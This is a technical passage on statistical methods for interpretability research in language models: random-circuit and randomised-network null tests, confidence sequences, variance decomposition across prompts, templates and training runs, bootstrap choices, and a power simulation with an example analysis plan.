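For a whole circuit, the natural comparison is a random circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to turn this comparison into formal tests. They examined two circuits that were known exactly, because a compiler had written them into small transformers, and four that researchers had found in trained models. They began with three strict criteria:

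- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
- Independence: after the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, which they assume is unnecessary.

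The compiled circuits met all three criteria. Of the others, only the induction circuit, which comes from a two-layer model, met two. It failed on equivalence. The circuits for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small met none. The results for the fourth circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation, are inconsistent. The main text describes it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than the reference edges.

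Under these criteria, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction data had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their tests miss a real departure. Their Bonferroni correction over edges also makes passing easier, because it lowers the chance that the test identifies an edge as unnecessary. In a search for important heads, the same correction makes the test stricter. The equivalence test described earlier would instead require evidence in the circuit's favour before it could pass.

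They also designed two more flexible tests that do put the burden of proof on the circuit. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With a sample of 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But both contain unneeded edges, and removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit left its faithfulness unchanged.

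The other flexible test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with that from knocking out a random circuit. All four discovered circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit. But for IOI and greater-than, replacing activations throughout the model with those from another prompt did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit by knockout damage alone.

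All these tests treat the circuit and the experimental settings as fixed. They don't account for the search that found the circuit, so they must be run on prompts that the search didn't use. Their conclusions may also change under a different ablation.

### Randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem, with methods that return plausible explanations even for a network with random weights. They correlated the activations of a randomly initialised BERT with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and many correlations were significant before correction.

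A correction for many tests would remove those correlations, but it wouldn't help when the random network really does contain the information. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the whole method on B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

They tried this on three probing tasks, each with 20 randomised networks. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. This can happen because a random network's activations still reflect which words a sentence contains. Probes for parts of speech remained significant only in the middle layers.

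The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word representations of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone contained information about location, but by the final layers the trained model was clearly better than the randomised ones.

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result becomes non-significant if even one random network matches the trained one. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially because the gap grew in later layers. With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, at least 239 random networks would be needed for any layer to reach significance.

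Méloux and colleagues themselves call this test a low bar. Passing it shows that training improved the score, but not that the model uses the information or that the explanation is correct. Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour could all beat every random network.

### Choosing the right null

Random weights can also be the wrong comparison. They change a network's activations, attention patterns and behaviour all at once, so a difference from the trained network may have nothing to do with the property being studied. The comparison is almost uninformative for ablation effects, because a random network can't do the task. Removing one of its heads disrupts little, so nearly any head in a trained network would look important beside it. A better control is the effect of ablating other heads in the same trained network.

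*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with recordings from human brains. It uses random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with the random-weight models shows whether training adds anything to what the architecture, the tokenizer and a fitted readout already predict. Shuffling labels would instead test the hypothesis that the activations and the labels are unrelated.

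Research on connectomes (maps of the connections in a nervous system) shows how much the choice of null model matters. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a network wired like a connectome initially seemed to learn faster than a randomly wired one. The advantage fell almost to zero when both started from the same random initialisation and the random wiring preserved each unit's number of connections. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes the general advice to constrain the null to the property under test, and gives another case in which following it changed the outcome.

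Applied to interpretability, this means choosing the null to match the claim.

| Comparison | What it preserves | What a better score than the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations predict the labels |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the method of analysis | Training improved the score |
| Random layers, trained word representations | Also what the model learned about single words | The trained layers add information |
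| Random heads from the same layers | The trained network and the number of heads per layer | The selected heads matter more than their neighbours |

### Looking more than once

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop once the evidence looks convincing. If there is no true effect, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false positive 14% of the time with five equally spaced looks and 19% with ten. A researcher who kept running the experiment until the result was significant would eventually get a false positive every time.

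The intervals that Asiaee calls Certified Interventional Fidelity allow for this. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously, so researchers can stop whenever they like. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends

√(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)), with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²),

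on either side of the average after n tests, where δ is 0.05. The values of δ_n add up to δ over all n, so the total chance of an error at any look stays within 5%. At n = 2,000 the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of bound at a single planned sample size.

A second version of the interval is usually much narrower. It tests each candidate value m of the true mean with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets that the mean isn't m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval contains every m for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, measuring recovery, the share of clean behaviour that patching restores. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting version established a mean recovery of at least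 0.90 after 102 tests, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

Researchers may also test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the estimand unchanged, they draw each intervention from a mixture of the original distribution and one aimed at failures, then multiply its score by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the mixture. They have to fix the sampling rule for each test before seeing that test's score, but the rule may depend on all earlier scores.

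The guarantees require bounded scores and inputs drawn independently from the stated distribution. Patching recovery can fall outside 0 to 1, so Asiaee clips it, and the interval then describes the mean of the clipped score. If a generator picks one of 15 templates at random for every prompt, the prompts are independent draws from that generator, and the interval is valid for its mix of templates but not for new templates.

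Each interval also covers only one quantity specified in advance. If researchers scan all 144 heads and report the best, one option Asiaee suggests is to divide δ by 144, which raises the amount the imaginary gambler must reach from 20 units to 2,880.

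## How are prompts, runs and models combined in one design?

A standard error clustered by template measures the uncertainty from the choice of templates for one fixed network. The spread between training runs shows how much the result varies across networks trained with the same recipe, for a fixed set of templates. To claim that a recipe produces an attention head that matters on a certain kind of sentence, experimenters need to combine both sources of uncertainty in one calculation. That calculation also shows whether to put more effort into prompts, templates or training runs.

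### The variance of a grand mean

Write the fall in log-probability on prompt i of template t in run r as

y_tir = μ + a_t + b_r + c_tr + d_ti + e_tir.

Here μ is the average over all such templates and runs, a_t is the deviation due to template t, and b_r is the deviation due to run r. The term c_tr is the extra deviation specific to run r on template t, d_ti is the deviation due to prompt i of that template, which is the same in every run, and e_tir is the remainder. The remainder reflects how individual prompts behave differently in different runs, not measurement noise, because ablating the same head on the same prompt twice gives the same number.

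With T templates, N prompts per template, and S runs that all see the same prompts, the variance of the overall average is

Var(ȳ) = σ²_template/T + σ²_run/S + σ²_template×run/(TS) + σ²_prompt/(TN) + σ²_residual/(TNS).

The formula divides each component by the number of independent draws of it. The prompt component has no S in its denominator, because running the same prompts through another network doesn't add prompts.

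Suppose the five components are 0.04, 0.01, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.10, in the order they appear in the formula. Every design below has 1,000 rows, so it needs 1,000 forward passes with the head ablated and 1,000 with the model intact. The middle columns show what each component contributes to the variance of the average.

| Runs | Templates | Prompts per template | Template | Run | Template × run | Prompt | Residual | Standard error |
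|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 0.072 |

Differences between prompts make up more than half the variance of a single row, but only about 1% of the variance of the average in the first design. Going from five runs to ten with the same number of rows barely helps, because it halves the number of distinct prompts.

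In the first design, the naive standard error is about 0.019, less than a sixth of the correct value for a claim about the recipe. Clustering by template raises it to 0.079, which is right for a claim about that one network but still too small for a claim about the recipe, because it leaves out the variance between runs. With a single run, the standard error for the recipe can't fall below √0.01 = 0.10, however many templates the experimenters write.

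### What a missing run costs

Estimating the run component takes more than one run, and substitutes can be far off. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of design choices. It used one seed per combination, so it had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most true effects were zero. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for an effect. Repeated runs later showed a standard deviation of 0.0036 between runs, which implies a standard error of 0.0018 for the same effect. The first estimate was probably too large because many of the effects were real.

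A single run can also make a finding look too strong. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated an attention head of Gemma 4 31B in a system trained on a task with cubes. In the first training run, this did 3.2 times as much damage as ablating a control head. When the system was retrained with five seeds, with Gemma itself kept frozen, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed, and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that evaluations usually report.

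Training runs take far more compute than forward passes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion training tokens for its experiments on three-billion-parameter models, while 2,000 forward passes on 20-token prompts process 40,000 tokens. That study ran most configurations once and trained two extra seeds for the configuration its conclusions depended on most. This compromise is sensible if the paper limits its claims about seeds to that configuration.

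A rough formula helps to divide a budget between runs and templates. Ignoring interactions, the variance with S runs, T templates and N prompts per template is a/S + b/T, where a is the run component and b is the template component plus 1/N of the prompt component. If a run uses k times as much of the budget as writing and checking a template, the best ratio of runs to templates is √(a/(bk)). With the components above, ten prompts per template and k = 100, the ratio is 0.041, or about one run for every 24 templates.

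### Generalizability theory

These calculations need estimates of the variance components. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, uses two kinds of study. A generalizability study, or G-study, is a pilot that crosses the relevant factors and estimates a variance component for each. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates in the variance formula to calculate the variance for other numbers of templates, prompts and runs. The table above is a small D-study.

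The estimates come from subtraction, as with the intraclass correlation. Suppose a pilot has five runs, 20 templates and ten prompts per template, and the variance of the five run averages is 0.0115. The template-by-run variance of 0.02 contributes 0.02/20 = 0.0010, and the residual variance of 0.10 contributes 0.10/200 = 0.0005. Subtracting both leaves 0.01 for the variance between runs. Template and prompt effects don't contribute to the variance of the run averages because every run uses the same templates and prompts.

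Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as they do for the variance between models, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does the same. This can lead experimenters to plan too few runs. If a pilot had only three runs and the true components were those above, the estimated run component would be zero about 12% of the time, and the experimenters would conclude that one run was enough.

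The theory also has a measure of how well a design tells cases apart, called the generalizability coefficient. It is the share of variance in the observed averages that comes from lasting differences between the cases. For comparing training runs, it is

σ²_run / [σ²_run + σ²_template×run/T + σ²_residual/(TN)].

The coefficient is 0.87 with 20 templates and ten prompts each. With one template and 1,000 prompts it falls to 0.33, so a ranking of runs by how much the head matters would mostly reflect that template's wording. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a coefficient of this kind to check whether a model ranks outcomes the same way when the measuring instrument changes.

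In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied both steps to pipelines in which language models answer questions or judge answers. The study neither measured nor altered activations, so it was not an interpretability study, but its judges resemble training runs in that there are only a few of them and they all score the same items.

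On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and the interaction between judge and response accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. The D-study, which uses these variance estimates to project the error of other designs, projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many ratings as the design with one judge and one prompt. In the safety application and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

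When Messing compared chatbots in pairs, more data made the naive 95% intervals less reliable. Their coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the average for one judge and one prompt rather than around the target. The corrected interval's coverage stayed at or above 95%. However, this interval is too wide for anyone interested only in those particular judges, because it also includes the uncertainty from using new ones.

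The variance components differed greatly between applications. On a multiple-choice benchmark without judges, most of the variance came from the questions, so the best plan was to use every available question before varying the prompts. Interpretability researchers therefore can't reuse Messing's components. They need a pilot study that measures the ablation or patching effect itself.

A D-study is also no more certain than its pilot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models with four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model) on four benchmarks, and had complete data for five models. Its generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The study projected a coefficient of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but the interval around 0.25 is so wide that the projection is little better than a guess.

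### Three ways to compute the uncertainty

The simplest method uses averages per unit. In the design with five runs and 20 templates, average all the rows in each run, and take the standard error of the five averages. On the components above, it would be about 0.048. This covers new runs but not new templates. Then average all the rows for each template, and take the standard error of the 20 averages, which would be about 0.057. This covers new templates but not new runs. For a claim about both, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root:

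√(0.048² + 0.057²) = 0.075.

The true value is 0.073. The sum is slightly too large because both parts include the template-by-run and residual terms. For the t distribution, with A and B as the squared standard errors from runs and templates, the approximate degrees of freedom are

(A + B)² / [A²/(S − 1) + B²/(T − 1)],

which is about 16 here. Krishnamachari considers averaging up to the highest independent level almost always the right first step for a student paper. With crossed factors there are two such levels, so experimenters have to do it twice.

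A mixed-effects model, shown earlier for templates and names, estimates all the components at once if it has a term for each:

`fall ~ 1 + (1 | template) + (1 | run) + (1 | template:run) + (1 | template:prompt)`.

A mixed model handles missing rows and unequal numbers of prompts better than the simple averages do. It assumes that the effects are normally distributed, that each factor has one variance, and that the analyst has listed the right terms. With few runs, it may estimate a variance component as zero. This happened in Mandujano Reyes's simulation of right-or-wrong answers. The fitted model set both variance components to zero and so behaved like an ordinary regression, although the simulated data were clustered. Anyone who uses a mixed model should therefore check the estimated components before reading the standard error.

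The third method is the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues, described earlier, with whole templates as the inputs. It draws runs and templates separately, then includes each row *r* × *t* times, where *r* is the number of times its run was drawn and *t* is the number of times its template was drawn. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this with people who respond to words. If a draw includes a person twice and a word three times, every row with that person and word appears six times.

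*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studied this method on about 100 million film ratings from Netflix. Ratings of the same film resemble one another, as do ratings by the same customer. A bootstrap over single ratings understated the contribution of films to the variance by a factor of about 56,000. Resampling films and customers separately gets the contribution of each nearly right but counts their interaction about three times. McCullagh had proved in 2000 that no resampling method in a very broad class is exact for crossed factors. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extended the analysis to more factors. With three factors, the bootstrap can count the three-way interaction about seven times. This overcounting can make an interval somewhat too wide, but that is usually acceptable in order to include every factor.

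With few runs, the bootstrap also errs in the other direction, because resampling S values understates their variance by a factor of (S − 1)/S. In the design with five runs, the two errors nearly cancel, and the bootstrap standard error would be about 0.072 instead of 0.073. The interval is still too narrow, because it doesn't use the wider t multiplier. With two runs, the standard error would be about 0.082 instead of 0.094. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method works for smooth statistics other than means, but only as the number of clusters grows. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) has four runs per setting, so it lists the four results, calls its bootstrap intervals descriptive, and notes that they leave out the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs.

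| | Averages per unit | Mixed-effects model | Bootstrap over runs and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | A complete table, and roughly normal averages | Normal effects, one variance per factor, the right terms | Independent runs and independent templates, many of each |
| With few runs | Wide interval, but usable | May set the run component to zero | Interval too narrow |
| Best suited to | Means | Missing or unequal data | Medians, shares and ratios |
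| How to check it | Repeat it in a spreadsheet | Inspect every estimated component | Compare it with the other methods on a simple mean |

It makes sense to start with the averages and use one of the other methods where the data or the statistic requires it. If two methods disagree greatly on a simple mean, one of them probably contains a mistake.

Leaving a factor out of the analysis can change the conclusion even when there are many runs. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT by swapping the gender of pronouns in its training data. One used the altered data from the start of training, and the other used it only in extra training at the end. They had 25 runs of each and measured bias over 60 occupations. Using the altered data from the start appeared to reduce bias more, but the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only runs, 0.053 when they resampled only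 occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

### Power by simulation

Power is the probability that a study will support a claim if the true effect has a given size. Chandrahas provides a formula and a simulation for power when comparing two language models on a set of questions. The simulation has a setting for difficulty that the two models share but none for training runs, so a crossed design needs a separate simulation.

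As before, the smallest fall that matters is 0.10 nats. The experimenters will claim that the head matters if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.10. They want to know how often they could make this claim if the true average fall is 0.30. The program below simulates complete datasets from the five components, analyses each one using averages per unit, and counts how often the interval meets this criterion.

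```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import t

def power(S, T, N, run=0.01, mean=0.30, smallest=0.10, reps=10_000):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
    hits = 0
    for _ in range(reps):
        y = (mean
             + rng.normal(0, 0.04**0.5, (1, T, 1))    # template
             + rng.normal(0, run**0.5,  (S, 1, 1))    # run
             + rng.normal(0, 0.02**0.5, (S, T, 1))    # template by run
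             + rng.normal(0, 0.20**0.5, (1, T, N))    # prompt
             + rng.normal(0, 0.10**0.5, (S, T, N)))   # residual
        A = y.mean(axis=(1, 2)).var(ddof=1) / S       # run averages
        B = y.mean(axis=(0, 2)).var(ddof=1) / T       # template averages
        df = (A + B)**2 / (A**2 / (S - 1) + B**2 / (T - 1))
        hits += y.mean() - t.ppf(0.975, df) * (A + B)**0.5 > smallest
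    return hits / reps
```

The next table gives the power to the nearest five percentage points for two values of the run component. Every design has ten prompts per template.

| Runs | Templates | Power, run component 0.01 | Power, run component 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 40 | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 85% | 70% |
| 10 | 40 | 95% | 80% |

If the run component is 0.01, doubling the templates helps as much as doubling the runs and takes far fewer resources. If it is 0.03, adding templates hardly helps. A pilot with a few runs can't reliably distinguish these two values, so it is safer to plan for the larger one.

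Experimenters should also run the program with the true mean set to 0.10, where the claim is false. The analysis should then accept the claim no more than about 2.5% of the time. With five runs and 20 templates, an analysis that counts rows as observations would accept it about 30% of the time. A simulation can expose this kind of fault before any training run starts. It can't show whether the assumed components are right, and it draws every effect from a normal distribution, so it would miss the consequences of an occasional failed run.

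### An analysis plan for the invented experiment

The original experiment, with five runs, ten templates and 50,000 rows, can serve as the pilot. Its run averages had a standard deviation of 0.186, which suggests a between-run variance component of about 0.03. The total variance across rows was 0.16, compared with the 0.39 used in the second power column, so the power calculation is probably conservative. The average fall in the pilot was 0.50, but the plan is based on a fall of 0.30 in case those five runs were unusual.

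| Item | Decision before collecting new data |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The mean fall in the log-probability of the right name when the experimenters replace the head's output with its output on the same template with three unrelated names. The mean is over sentences of this kind and over training runs of the recipe. |
| Choice of head | In each run, the head that attends most strongly to the name mentioned once, measured on templates that the main analysis doesn't use. |
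| Unit of analysis | The training run and the template. Prompts are repeated measurements within a template. |
| Sample | Ten new runs, 40 new templates and ten prompts per template, with every prompt going through every run: 4,000 rows. |
| Effect size | Primary: the mean fall in nats, with a 95% interval. Secondary: each run's average, the share of runs above 0.10, and the mean fall minus that from ablating the other heads in the same layer. |
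| Resampling | The primary interval comes from run and template averages. A bootstrap that redraws both is a check, and the paper will report both intervals. |
| Exclusions | Remove names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, before running any model. Keep prompts that the model gets wrong. Replace a run only if training stops before the last step. |
| Stopping rule | Train all ten runs, then analyse the data once. Treat any later runs as a new study. |
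| Decision | Above 0.10 throughout the 95% interval: the head matters. Within ±0.10 throughout the 90% interval: its average effect is negligible. Anything else: inconclusive. |
| Scope of the claim | This recipe, and English sentences of this kind with names from the list. No claim about other recipes or about language models in general. |

Several entries come from mistakes that other studies have found. Huang found a faulty ablation, so the experimenters should also check their ablation code on a small example before they start. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure in advance and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they look favourable.

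Exclusion rules can change the result substantially. Messing left out one version of a multiple-choice prompt because it didn't ask for a letter, and many of the answers were cut off. Without that version, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of average accuracy. If Messing had kept it and marked those answers wrong, the figure would have been 70%. The exclusion was reasonable, but readers need to know about it. In the plan above, no exclusion depends on the size of the fall. Dropping prompts that a model gets wrong would remove different prompts in different runs and so change the population.

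Ten runs also allow a sign test over runs, which doesn't assume normality. If the average fall is positive in all ten, the test gives p = 0.002. Five runs would be too few for it to reach the 5% level. The result generalizes only to new runs on the same templates, so the test only supplements the main interval.

If the experimenters can do only one training run, they can keep most of the plan. The template becomes the only unit of analysis, the interval is computed from the 40 template averages, and the standard error would be about 0.047 given the components above. The estimand and the scope must then be limited to that one trained model instead of the recipe.
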